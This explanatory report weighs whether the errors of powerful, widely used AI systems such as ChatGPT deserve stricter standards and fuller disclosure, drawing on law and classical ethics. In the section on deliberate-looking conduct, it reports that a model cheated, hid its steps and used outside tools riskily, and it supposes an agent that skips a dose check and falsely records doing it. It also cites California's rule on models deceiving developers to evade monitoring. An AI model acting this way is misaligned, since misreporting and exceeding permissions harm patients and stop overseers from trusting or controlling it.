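# Should the errors of powerful, widely used AI systems face stricter standards and fuller disclosure than those of weaker ones?

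## What counts as an error, a powerful system and a stricter standard

Every AI system makes mistakes, but the potential damage varies enormously between systems. A few general-purpose assistants answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, while other programs serve one benefits office or a circle of friends. People who write about AI law and ethics disagree over whether the organisations behind powerful, widely used systems should face stricter rules on errors than others do, and whether they should have to tell the public more when something goes wrong. Some of that disagreement arises because "error", "powerful" and "stricter" each have several meanings.

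Suppose a parent asks a program how much fever medicine to give a small child, and a misplaced decimal point makes the dose in the answer ten times too high. The mistake is the same for the child whether the program is a hobbyist's, with fifty people a day asking about their health, or ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The difference is how often it happens. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January, reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions. If one person in 100,000 got this wrong answer, a rate invented for illustration, ChatGPT would give it to 400 people a day, while the hobbyist's program would give it to one person about every five and a half years.

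### Errors and incidents

An error is an output or action of a system that is wrong, or that its developer, deployer or user did not want, whether or not it causes harm. The tenfold dose is an error even if the parent notices it and ignores the answer. The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to a particular use, such as a hospital that installs a chatbot.

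Software engineers often use "error" for the cause of a wrong output rather than the output itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error is a bad state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the error as it appears in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to do its job within set limits. By these definitions, the tenfold dose would be a failure, and the error would be the state or action that led to it. The everyday sense suits an argument about disclosure better, because people outside the company see the output but seldom the state that produced it.

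Regulators mostly write about "incidents", an even narrower term. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues compared the main definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) and found that they disagree about events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if it leads to harm, for example to someone's health, property or rights. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly still, covering death, serious damage to health and a few other grave outcomes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses. So if a pharmacist catches the tenfold dose in time, the event belongs in the database but doesn't meet the OECD's or the EU's definition. The OECD calls such an event a "hazard", which it defines as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident (quoted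 in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

How to count errors is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads over many people and many deployments of a model, is one incident or many. The choice matters here because the 400 daily overdoses look like a public health problem if they are counted as 400 incidents, but roughly like the hobbyist's single bug if they are counted as one defect.

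### What makes a system powerful

People usually use "powerful" to cover four properties of a system without distinguishing them: its capability, its reach, the authority of its role and how hard its effects are to undo. This report uses "leverage" to mean how much a system's errors can affect the world, given all four.

A system's capability is what it can do, whatever people use it for, and its reach is the number of people or decisions it affects. The EU's AI Act names the two separately in its definition of a general-purpose model's "systemic risk." As the law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes the definition, the risk must be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact because of the model's reach or its effects on areas such as public health and safety.

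Authority of role is the extent to which an output settles a matter. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) gives examples of automated outputs ranging from a restaurant suggestion to the refusal of bail and the award of a donor organ to another patient. Canada's federal government uses a similar property to decide which systems its rules cover, so even a very simple program can fall under them. Under its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

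The Canadian rules also take into account how hard the effects are to undo. Departments fill in a scored questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which sorts projects into four impact levels partly by how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. An earlier wording, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". The Partnership on AI, a non-profit body, has proposed a similar approach for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It would match the real-time detection of failures to an action's stakes and reversibility, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026).

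These properties often travel together, but they don't have to. Four cases pull them apart.

| Case | Capability | Reach | Authority of role | Difficulty of undoing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model, widely used | High | Hundreds of millions of people | Mostly advice, some actions | Anything from trivial to permanent |
| Strong model confined to a laboratory | High | Staff and testers | Little outside the laboratory | Low while the confinement holds |
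| Simple score that decides welfare claims | Low | One agency's claimants | High | Often high |
| Hobby chatbot | Low | A few dozen people | Almost none | Usually low |

ChatGPT is the obvious example of a strong, widely used model, and its authority is growing. In July 2026 CBS News reported, in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, that OpenAI had announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for users' medical records. This gives users more reason to treat an answer about a dose as advice on their own case. OpenAI also sells agents called "dots" that act without a prompt. With permission they can sign in to a user's accounts on websites, and they can pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The confirmation step limits the agents' authority but doesn't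 change their capability.

A recent example comes close to the laboratory case. OpenAI dropped the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, a day before its annual conference, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that stays inside a company can be extremely capable but reach almost no one. It still has some leverage, because confinement can fail. California's law on frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) allows for this by counting the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury.

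The welfare score is nearly the reverse. It might add up a dozen facts about a claimant and stop payments above some threshold, which a clerk could do by hand. Yet a wrong result can leave someone unable to pay the rent, and repayment six months later won't restore a flat they have already lost. The hobby chatbot scores low on everything. But if it is a strong model rented from a large developer and given a new name, the same wrong dose may appear in many other products built on that model. The error's reach then depends on how widely the model is used, however few people use the chatbot.

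A rule with a capability threshold would therefore cover the laboratory model but not the welfare score, and a rule based on authority would do the opposite. People who agree that "powerful AI" deserves tougher treatment may have different systems in mind.

### What "stricter" can mean

A stricter standard can mean a stricter standard of care. The standard of care is the set of precautions that a developer or deployer must take for an error not to count as its fault. A stricter one requires more precautions, such as additional testing, outside review, or a human check before the output takes effect. Canada's rules work this way. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a project at impact level 1 needs no peer review, levels 2 and 3 need at least one outside expert, and departments should consult more experts as the level rises.

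A stricter standard can also mean a lower tolerated error rate. This differs from requiring more precautions, because a developer might take every required precaution and still have a system that errs too often, or take very few and be lucky. It is also unclear whether the limit should apply to the rate per answer or the total number of errors. Holding ChatGPT and the hobbyist's program to the same rate per answer, say one wrong dose in 100,000, allows ChatGPT 800,000 times as many wrong doses, because 800,000 times as many people ask. Holding them to the same total number would require ChatGPT's rate to be 800,000 times lower, which may be unachievable. Most people who want a lower rate presumably want something between these two, but they seldom specify what.

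"Stricter" can also mean harsher judgement after an error. Both programs might be held to the same precautions and tolerated error rate, but face different blame, fines or damages once the wrong dose has gone out.

Finally, a stricter standard can mean a wider duty to disclose. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian departments to publish the final results of the impact assessment before an automated decision system goes into production, and to give people notice before decisions. These requirements concern the system and its risks, so a duty to disclose errors would go further by covering what went wrong once people were using the system.

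A person can consistently accept some of these and reject others, because an argument for one meaning doesn't automatically support the rest. Someone who thinks that heavy penalties lead companies to hide their mistakes might want more precaution and more disclosure for high-leverage systems, but no harsher judgement. Someone who distrusts regulators' ability to pick the right tests might want the reverse, with large damages after the fact and the choice of precautions left to the developer.

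All four are about how AI systems compare with one another. A separate complaint is that people hold machines in general to a higher standard than humans. Müller cites Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, who argued in 2019 that people may apply such a double standard to explanation, by demanding reasons for automated decisions when human decision-makers sometimes fail to give reasons for theirs. Someone could think this complaint justified and still want ChatGPT to meet a tougher standard than the hobby chatbot.

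### Innocent mistakes, negligence and conduct that looks deliberate

The same wrong dose can be an innocent mistake or the result of negligence. Suppose it came from a misprint in a reputable medical reference, and the developer missed it despite testing the model carefully on dosing questions. The developer met the standard of care, so the mistake is innocent. But if the developer's own tests had turned up misplaced decimal points and it released the model without fixing them, it was negligent. The boundary depends on the standard of care. If the law began to require a second, independent check on every dose, an error that was innocent last year would be negligent this year, even if the software hadn't changed.

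As AI systems act on their own, errors more often arise in a different way. Suppose a hospital's agent is told to check each dose against a database, but skips the check and records that it made it. Nobody told it to do this, and "mistake" seems a poor word for it. TVN24 reported roughly this sort of conduct by GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said strayed from instructions too often, tended to cheat, did not always disclose its steps, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that was risky. The law has begun to treat such conduct as a category. California's law counts it as a critical safety incident when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk by doing so, even if no one is harmed.

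"Looks deliberate" describes behaviour, so one can apply it without deciding whether software has intentions. Ezell and colleagues call slips such as misreading a request "cognitive errors", and treat them as the last step in a causal sequence that starts with system factors like training data and contextual factors like the tools an agent can use. Deliberate-looking conduct presumably has such causes too, so even if the skipped check looks deliberate, the people who chose the agent's training data or gave it access to tools may have been negligent or may have done nothing wrong. Whether the agent could bear responsibility depends partly on whether responsibility attaches to a role or to the agent that fills it.

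### Public disclosure and confidential reporting

"Disclosure" can mean public disclosure, which tells everyone about an error, or a confidential report to an authority. The authority may then investigate or order a fix without the public knowing. In the dosing case, a confidential report would tell a regulator about the decimal point error but not the parents who had already received the wrong answer. Anyone can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, and the entries are public. The EU's and California's incident rules instead require reports to authorities.

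Disclosure can also vary in detail, whoever receives it. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to a later report. The OECD's framework covers more from the start, including whether over-reliance, intentional misuse or human error played a part. "More disclosure" could therefore describe a company that tells the whole world very little or one that tells a single office nearly everything.

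### The three main views

The stricter-standard view holds that powerful, widely used AI systems should meet more demanding standards for errors, and that their developers and deployers should disclose those errors more fully. On this view, OpenAI should do more testing than a hobbyist to prevent its system from recommending a wrong dose, and should publish a fuller account if the system recommends one.

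The single-standard view holds that one rule, based on harm and what the system is used for, should govern the errors of all systems. A program that gives out doses would fall under the rule for giving out doses, whether it has fifty users or a billion.

The comparative view holds that a system should be judged against whatever people would use in its place. How much a dosing error counts then depends on whether a parent using the system would otherwise have phoned a pharmacist, searched the web or guessed.

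## Classical arguments that power makes a fault graver

Long before AI, people argued over whether rulers, priests and teachers should be held to stricter account for their faults than others. Most of those who said yes had deliberate wrongdoing in mind, and all of them were writing about human beings, whereas an AI system may recommend a wrong dose without anyone intending it. Whether their arguments apply to AI therefore depends on why they thought power makes a fault worse, since some of their reasons require a guilty person while others require only a large effect.

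### Harm and imitation

Cicero's *de Legibus*, a dialogue on law from the 50s BC, tells how people teased Lucius Lucullus, a former consul, about his magnificent villa at Tusculum. Lucullus replied that two of his neighbours, a knight and the son of a former slave, also had magnificent villas, and that he should be allowed what men of lower rank enjoyed. His defence is close to the single-standard view, since it applies the same rule to the same conduct, whoever is responsible. Cicero answers that the neighbours got their ambitions from Lucullus, and that without his example everyone would have condemned their villas. He argues that the vices of the great do damage both directly and through the people who copy them, and that such men "do more harm by their example than by the crimes they commit."

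Cicero offers little evidence that the manners of the people follow those of the leading men. He says anyone who looks into history will find this, but he doesn't go through any cases. He also thinks a handful of prominent people can reform a state as easily as corrupt it, so his argument gives the powerful more credit for good conduct as well as more blame for bad.

Thomas Hobbes develops the same thought into a general account of how bad a crime is in *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that some crimes are worse than others, against the ancient Stoics, who held that all wrongs are equal. He agrees that every crime departs from the law, as every crooked line departs from the straight, but some lines are more crooked than others, and killing a hen isn't as bad as killing one's father. He measures a crime by how malignant its cause is, how contagious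 its example is, how much harm follows, and the circumstances of time, place and person.

Power can make a crime worse by the first three of these measures. For Hobbes, a man who breaks the law because he trusts his strength, riches or friends to defeat it does worse than one who hopes to escape notice, because he has contempt for the law, which the other man still fears. An act is also worse when it harms many people rather than a few. And crimes that also do harm in future, by example, which Hobbes calls "fertile", are worse than "barren" ones, whose harm ends with the act. His examples of people whose crimes are fertile include authorised preachers, professors of law, and anyone with such a reputation for wisdom that many follow his advice.

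A software error can harm people directly and by example, and it helps to count the two separately. In the invented ChatGPT example, the 400 wrong doses a day would happen without any imitation, because the same error reaches many users. Imitation would add to these if, for instance, parents passed the dose on to friends or other websites copied it. How often that happens is a question about behaviour that neither Cicero nor Hobbes can settle.

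### Trust placed in teachers

The people on Hobbes's list have a large audience that also has reason to believe them. In the New Testament letter that carries his name, James advises that few people should become teachers, because teachers, himself included, will face a stricter judgement (3:1). He then gives something like a reason when he says that everyone stumbles in what they say, and that speech has effects far out of proportion to its size, as a small rudder turns a large ship and a small fire burns down a forest. James doesn't distinguish here between lies and honest mistakes, and since he thinks everyone stumbles, he presumably expects teachers to make some of each. He is advising people who don't yet teach to leave the work to others if they can't bear the stricter judgement.

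Hobbes argues that someone who errs by following a state-authorised teacher or interpreter is less at fault than someone who follows his own reasoning, and usually isn't at fault at all, unless he breaks an evident law or denies the sovereign's power. If his trust was reasonable, more of the blame belongs with the teacher. By the same reasoning, a parent who gives a wrong dose on the advice of a hospital's chatbot has a better excuse than one who relied on a hobbyist's program, and the hospital is more to blame than the hobbyist. The comparison is loose, since Hobbes's excuse depends on public authorisation, which most chatbots lack.

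Hobbes also argues that faulty reasoning can make a private person's crime less serious but can't excuse it. It helps people in public office even less, because by taking the post they claimed the competence they now say they lacked. A company that advertises its system as a source of health advice is in a similar position if it later argues that nobody should have expected the system to get decimal points right.

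Some faults also damage the trust itself. Hobbes argues that a judge who takes a bribe does worse than a swindler who cheats someone of a larger sum, because the judge wrongs the losing party and also leaves people unable to rely on any judgment, so they turn to force and private revenge.

### Visibility

In *Tsze-Chang*, the nineteenth book of the *Analects*, Confucius's disciple Tsze-kung compares the faults of the "superior man" to eclipses of the sun and moon. Everyone sees them, and once he has changed, everyone looks up to him again. "Superior man" is a common translation of a word that originally meant a prince's son, as the translator notes in *The Analects of Confucius* (1995), and Confucius gave it a special meaning. The remark might therefore be about people of high rank, good character, or both. Tsze-kung doesn't say that a visible fault deserves a heavier punishment. Earlier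 in the book, another disciple, Tsze-hsiâ, says that the mean man is sure to gloss over his faults, so the contrast seems to be between correcting a fault openly and covering it up.

Mencius, a later Confucian, applied the image to an honest mistake. In *Gong Sun Chou II*, the king of Qi is ashamed after the people of Yan rebel, and a courtier talking to Mencius tries to excuse him with a precedent. The duke of Zhou, regarded by everyone as a sage, had appointed his elder brother to oversee a territory, and the brother used it to rebel. The courtier argues that the duke was unkind if he knew this would happen and unwise if he didn't, and that if a sage could fail, so could a king. Mencius accepts that the duke made a mistake, but says that he didn't know, which was natural in a younger brother. He adds that the superior men of old corrected their errors in full view, while those of his own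 day persist in theirs and then make excuses. Because Mencius forgives the mistake and condemns only the response to it, his position gives good support to a wider duty to disclose but hardly any to harsher judgement.

In *Catiline's War*, Sallust has Julius Caesar argue that visibility limits what the powerful may do. The Roman Senate was deciding in 63 BC what to do with a group of captured conspirators, and Caesar spoke for imprisoning them rather than executing them. He says that few people hear of it when an obscure man does wrong in anger, but the whole world knows what the powerful do, and so "in the highest position there is the least freedom of action." He adds that what people call anger in others, they call cruelty in a ruler.

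Public attention alone seems a weak reason to judge a fault more harshly, since an unjust order is equally unjust whether or not the governor who gave it is found out. Caesar makes a better argument about precedent later in the speech. The thirty men whom Sparta set over Athens began by killing the worst citizens without trial, to general applause, and went on to kill good and bad alike. He concludes that bad precedents start in good cases. A senate that executes guilty men without regard to the law gives a later, worse government a precedent to cite, while an angry private citizen does not. Caesar may have had political motives, but the argument doesn't depend on his sincerity.

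These writers could assume that everyone sees what the powerful do, but that is often false of AI systems. A parent who is shown a wrong dose cannot know that 399 other people got the same answer that day. Often only the developer or deployer can see the pattern. A duty of public disclosure would make the errors of a widely used system roughly as visible as Tsze-kung and Caesar assumed, and would make it harder to do what Mencius complained of.

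### Knowledge

The *Manusmriti*, or Laws of Manu, an ancient Indian code, contains the most exact version of the idea that people of higher rank should face heavier penalties. Where a common man would pay a fine of one karshapana, a coin, the king must pay a thousand. For theft, the guilt is eightfold for a Shudra, the lowest of the four classes, 16-fold for a Vaishya, 32-fold for a Kshatriya, and 64-fold, 100-fold or 128-fold for a Brahmin, the highest. The code justifies the theft figures on the ground that each offender knows the nature of the offence, but it gives no reason for the king's fine beyond calling it the settled rule.

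This is caste law, not an early form of accountability. It assigns people their rank by birth and presumes that knowledge comes with rank. Other verses in the same chapter reverse the scale, so that a Brahmin who insults someone of a lower caste pays a small fine, while a Shudra who insults a Brahmin suffers corporal punishment. One can still take a narrower claim from the theft rule, that doing wrong is worse when the wrongdoer clearly understands that it is wrong.

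Luke's Gospel makes the same claim without reference to caste. In a parable, a servant who knew what his master wanted and didn't do it gets a severe beating, while one who didn't know gets a light one. Ignorance lessens the fault but doesn't remove it. The passage ends with the more general principle that much will be required of anyone who has received much (12:48), which covers resources and abilities as well as knowledge.

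Knowing about a defect makes a developer's fault graver, whether or not the developer is powerful. A hobbyist who noticed misplaced decimal points in testing and released the program anyway knew as much about the defect as a large company would have. Large developers often know more, because they run more tests and see more conversations, but it is their knowledge that makes the fault graver, and their size is only a sign of that knowledge. Resources are more closely tied to power. A company with thousands of engineers can build a second check on every dose, which one person working at weekends may be unable to do. This is a reason to ask the company for more precautions, whether or not it has done anything wrong yet.

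### Aquinas and the exception for weakness

Thomas Aquinas brings several of these reasons together, and then limits them, in *Whether the excellence of the person sinning aggravates the sin*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He starts with three objections to his own view that it does. First, Scripture describes God as merciful to those who seek him wholeheartedly, so sins should count less against the excellent. Second, God shows no favouritism, so he wouldn't punish one person more than another for the same sin. Third, nobody should be worse off because of something good, which would happen if a person's goodness made an act more blameworthy.

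Aquinas answers by dividing sins in two. Some take people unawares, through the weakness of human nature, and these count less against a more virtuous person, who is less negligent in guarding against them. Others come from deliberation, and these count more against a person the more excellent that person is. He gives four reasons:

- Someone with more knowledge and virtue can resist sin more easily. Here he quotes Luke's servant who knew his master's will.
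- Every advantage is a gift from God, so a sinner who has more of them shows more ingratitude. This includes worldly advantages such as power.
- The act may clash with the sinner's position, as when a prince, the guardian of justice, violates it, or a priest breaks a vow of chastity.
- The sins of the great set a bad example. They are more notorious, and people resent them more.

The objections have short answers. The text about mercy refers to faults of weakness. God shows no favouritism in punishing the great more severely, because their excellence makes the sin graver. And the excellent person suffers for misusing the good, not for having it.

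Honest errors most resemble the faults covered by Aquinas's exception, so on his account the excellence of whoever makes them should lighten the judgement. His reason is as much about evidence as mercy, since a slip by someone known to be careful is more likely to be one that care couldn't have prevented. But the exception depends on diligence, not on wealth or might, so a powerful developer that tests carelessly can't use it.

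Suppose a fault in a dosing program appears once in 10,000 questions. A hobbyist who tries 100 questions before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a large developer that tries 100,000 should see it about ten times. If both release the fault, the hobbyist could plead that a small program can't do much testing, but the developer must have ignored its own results or failed to read them. If the fault instead appears once in 10 million questions, even the large developer has only about a 1% chance of finding it, so it has a good claim to be innocent. More testing therefore earns a developer more forgiveness for rare errors and less for common ones.

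The exception deals only with blame. If 40 million people a day each asked the system one such question, the rare fault would still give four of them a wrong answer, and their children would be in as much danger as if someone had been careless. Not every tradition was so lenient toward honest mistakes, either. Leviticus 4 requires sacrifices even for unintentional sins, and they vary with the offender's office.

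### Acton, Creighton and the lack of legal checks

Hobbes's account leaves out the sovereign, the most powerful person. Hobbes says that when a sovereign orders something that contradicts his own earlier law, the order cancels the law for that case, so whoever obeys has committed no crime. In April 1887, the English historians Lord Acton and Mandell Creighton argued in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* about how to judge people in a roughly similar position. Acton thought Creighton's history of the papacy was far too gentle with popes who had set up or permitted the Inquisition.

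Acton understood Creighton to mean that historians should presume popes and kings to have done no wrong. Acton thought that any presumption should be against the powerful, "increasing as the power increases." He gave two reasons. One is that power tends to corrupt, so a powerful person is more likely to be guilty. The other is that "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." In a teaching edition of Acton's letter, the editor explains historic responsibility as the later judgement of historians. If no court will try a king, only historians are left to hold him to account, and they shouldn't begin by assuming his innocence.

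A presumption affects how much evidence it takes to find someone at fault, not how grave the fault is. Acton insisted on a single standard for what counts as a fault, and he complained that Creighton was lowering the moral code out of respect for rank. He said people would hang a man of no position for murder but look for excuses when Elizabeth I asks a gaoler to kill Mary, Queen of Scots. He wanted the same code for both, with more suspicion of the queen. He also believed that whoever authorises a crime shares the guilt of the person who commits it, so he held Pope Sixtus IV responsible for the Spanish Inquisition.

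Creighton replied that people engaged in great affairs act for an institution or an idea, and that their wrongdoing, though still wrong, isn't quite the same as wrongdoing for personal gain. He compared a murderer with a careless doctor whose patient would probably have died anyway, and whose carelessness is hard to prove. There is a little of the comparative view in this, since it judges the doctor partly by what would have happened without him. Creighton also thought that persecutors who sincerely believed heresy to be a crime may have made an intellectual mistake rather than a moral one, and he doubted that hanging every statesman in Europe would improve matters. But he conceded that Pope Sixtus IV's responsibility was graver than he had admitted, because "I think he knew better."

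The two men were closer than their tone suggests, at least about people who knew what they were doing. Where they differ, Acton's point about legal checks seems stronger than his point about corruption, because we can verify whether the checks exist. By the same reasoning, where a state audits its officials, as Athens did, historians have less missing legal accountability to make up for, and outsiders have less reason to presume wrongdoing. For an AI company, the strength of that presumption would depend on how much regulators, courts and independent researchers can find out without the company's help.

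### Responsibility as a function of power

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), was more interested in duties towards the future than in blame for past faults. He thought that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and the near term because human action seldom reached further, and that modern technology had changed this by giving people power over distant places and later generations. He distinguished being answerable for what one has done from being responsible for something because its welfare lies in one's power. His models for the second are a parent with a newborn child and a statesman. Neither has done anything wrong, but their responsibility is large because so much depends on them, and it grows with their power.

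This argument supports a stricter standard of care better than most of the older ones, since it applies before anything has gone wrong and doesn't require a bad motive. It gives less guidance on how much care is enough. Jonas proposed that when the stakes are very high, predictions of disaster should count for more than predictions of benefit. A developer who followed this rule strictly might make its system refuse every medical question, and parents who would have received a correct dose would have to guess. The rule is more plausible for threats to the survival of humanity, which Jonas had in mind.

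Mencius describes an official whose responsibility exceeds his power. He told the governor of Ping Lu that thousands of his people had died or scattered in years of famine, and the governor protested that it wasn't in his power to act. Mencius then asked whether a man who takes charge of another person's cattle and can't find pasture should give them back or stand by and watch them die. The governor admitted his guilt. If a developer can't make dosing answers reliable enough for the number of people who depend on them, the equivalent of returning the cattle would be to withdraw that function until it can.

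### Equal punishment and protection for officials

In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria opposed the privileges that spared nobles and argued that they should receive the same punishments as the lowest citizens. Some objected that an equal punishment isn't really equal, because a nobleman has a more refined upbringing and his disgrace spreads over a famous family. Beccaria replied that the measure of punishment is the injury to the public, not the sensitivity of the criminal, and that this injury is greater when the offender is someone society has favoured.

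That addition makes him less of an opponent of Cicero and Hobbes than he first appears. He rejects rank as a reason for a different penalty but lets position count through the harm it does. He also distrusted grading crimes by their sinfulness because people can't see into one another's hearts, which is a problem for anyone who wants courts to apply Aquinas's scale. History gives some support to his distrust of ranks in law. *Manusmriti* makes a Brahmin pay more for theft but less for an insult. When a law treats people differently by status, those with status usually have a say in whom it favors.

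Other legal doctrines go further and protect powerful people from the consequences of their mistakes. In *Bradley v. Fisher* (1871) the US Supreme Court held that a lawyer couldn't sue a judge for striking him off the list of attorneys, even if the judge had acted maliciously. The reasoning is that judges would decide timidly if they feared a lawsuit from the loser of every case. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the court applied this protection even to an Indiana judge who had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The girl believed she was having her appendix out. Many other American officials have weaker protection and are liable for damages only if they violate a clearly established right.

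The case for these doctrines is strongest when someone has to decide, the facts are uncertain, and excessive caution also does harm. All three can be true of a question about a sick child's medicine. If a developer faced ruinous damages for every wrong dose, it might make its system refuse to answer, which isn't safe either.

But judges receive this protection within a legal system that can correct many errors without punishing the person who made them. They usually sit in public and often give reasons, and the losing side can generally appeal. In *Stump* the girl had no notice and no realistic chance to appeal, which is much of why the result is so disturbing. Someone who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot is in a similar position, because they cannot appeal and the child may already have taken the medicine. An AI developer that wants the latitude judges have would need to offer something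 in return, and openness about errors is an obvious candidate.

### Reasons that need a culprit and reasons that don't

Suppose the developer took every reasonable precaution, and the dose still came out ten times too high. Even with no one to blame, the error would harm large numbers of people, others might copy the answer, and the parent would have reasonably trusted a source that presented itself as competent. Jonas's duty of care would also still apply. These considerations all rest on effects, so they can apply to software whether or not it has anything like a mind.

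Ingratitude can't be carried over to AI systems in this way. Nothing in Aquinas suggests how a program could be ungrateful for its abilities, and a program that adds up facts about welfare claimants can't break a vow. Temptation is also a doubtful fit, because ChatGPT doesn't become greedier as it gains users, although the people who run it might. It is harder to tell whether the argument from knowledge applies. A model that gets a dose wrong may give the right one when someone rephrases the question, so in a sense it has the information. But Luke's servant understood what his master wanted and chose not to do it, and it is at least unclear whether any present system does that when it misplaces a decimal point.

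Acton's presumption rests on two claims, that power corrupts and that legal checks on the powerful are missing. The first is about human character, but the second is about who can find out what happened, and it holds even if everyone at an AI company is honest. If only the developer has the test results and conversation records, it is reasonable to ask the developer to show that it took proper care, instead of asking an injured family to show that it didn't.

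An error's effects are a good reason to take more precautions and to tell people about it, but a weaker reason for harsher blame, because the size of a harm doesn't show that anyone deserves blame for it. A larger fine for an innocent error would need another justification, such as compensating the victims or encouraging developers to look for unknown faults. But the managers who saw misplaced decimal points in the test results and released the system anyway knew about the fault and could have fixed it, so the reasons that require guilt can apply to them even where they make no sense for the program.

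## Responsibility of the office and of the person, applied to software

A hospital's dosing chatbot and a school's maths tutor may run on the same model. Role-based responsibility attaches to an office or function, whoever or whatever fills it, so a stricter standard for advising patients would cover the chatbot but not the tutor. Person-based responsibility attaches to a particular agent because of its knowledge, abilities, intentions or character, so a stricter standard for very capable models would cover both. Ancient law had to deal with cases where the two kinds of responsibility led to different results, because people take up offices, make mistakes in them and leave.

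### Offerings graded by office

Leviticus 4 prescribes sacrifices for people who unintentionally break a commandment. Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* divides the chapter into four cases by rank: the high priest, the whole congregation, a ruler and a common person. The priest and the congregation each owe a bull, the ruler a male goat, and the common person a female goat or lamb. The priest owes a more expensive animal than the ruler, even though a king commands an army and a high priest doesn't. This may be because *Leviticus 4:3, 23, 28* says only of the priest that his sin can "bring guilt on the people." Authority over what others believe to be right seems to matter more here than military power.

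In the translation on BibleServer, the congregation may have sinned without noticing, and its duty to offer the bull begins when the sin becomes known. Discovery creates this public duty without making the original act any worse.

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 AD, includes rules for kings and high priests who err and leave office. A king who errs during his reign and loses the throne before bringing his offering still owes the king's goat, and a high priest who acts on his own mistaken ruling and then leaves office still owes the bull (Horayot 3:1). If they err after leaving office, the former king is treated like a commoner, but the former high priest still owes a bull (Horayot 3:2). Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator, explains that a high priest keeps his holiness when he stops serving. Kingship is therefore like a job, while the high priesthood is more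 like a lasting change in the person.

Under a third rule, in Horayot 3:3, both men owe only what a commoner owes for errors made before their appointment. Rabbi Shimon adds that they owe nothing if the error came to light only after the appointment. His exemption would be a poor rule for disclosure, since anyone expecting a promotion would have a reason not to look into his own past. But the offerings were rites of atonement, not penalties, and the rabbis compiled these rules after the Romans had destroyed the Temple, when nobody could bring the animals.

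A rule based on a model's capability treats the model like the priest, because its abilities stay the same when a hospital stops using it and a quiz company starts. Basing the rule on use instead treats the model like the king. Current laws include both kinds of rule, and some rules are based on the company instead.

### The audit at Athens

In the fourth century BC, Athenian magistrates had to pass an audit, the *euthyna*, when they left office, even if nobody had accused them of anything. Aristotle's *Constitution of the Athenians* describes ten auditors, chosen by lot, who received accounts from everyone who had held any office and brought them before a jury. An examiner from each tribe then sat in public during market hours. For three days anyone could hand him a whitened tablet naming a magistrate, an alleged offence and a suitable penalty. If the examiner thought there was a case, he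 passed it on, and a jury made the final decision.

Efstathiou notes in *Euthyna procedure in 4th c. Athens* that the papyrus is damaged at this point and that some scholars read thirty days instead of three. It is also unclear whether every magistrate went before the jury or only those whose accounts looked wrong.

The orator Aeschines described who had to account for their conduct in his speech against the politician Ctesiphon, available in translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts. The duty applied to priests and priestesses, although their job was to pray, to the rich citizens who paid for warships themselves, and even to the Areopagus, the city's most respected court. Aeschines had a motive to make the duty sound universal, because he was prosecuting Ctesiphon over an honour for Demosthenes, who had not yet passed his audit. But Aristotle also writes that the auditors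 dealt with everyone who had held office.

Aeschines expected Demosthenes to object that he had given his own money for the city's walls, and that nobody audits a gift. Aeschines replied that Demosthenes should still have let the herald ask, as the law required, whether anyone wished to bring a charge. A developer that gives its chatbot away might make a similar objection, and the same reply applies, because a parent who gets the wrong dose from a free chatbot is no better off than one who gets it from a paid one.

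Athenian law also made it hard for officials to escape before the audit. According to Aeschines, an official who hadn't yet passed could not leave the country, dedicate his property to a god, bequeath it, or be adopted into another family. Even an official who had handled no public money had to file a statement that he had "neither received nor spent any public funds."

The duty to give an account came with the office, but much of the punishment depended on what the person had done. A magistrate convicted of embezzlement or bribery repaid ten times the sum, while one convicted of "unfair dealing" paid only the assessed amount, or double if he was late. The system could be harsh on honest people, since Aeschines praises the Areopagus for punishing its members even for mistakes. Still, it shows that a city can demand an account from everyone in office without presuming that they did anything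 wrong.

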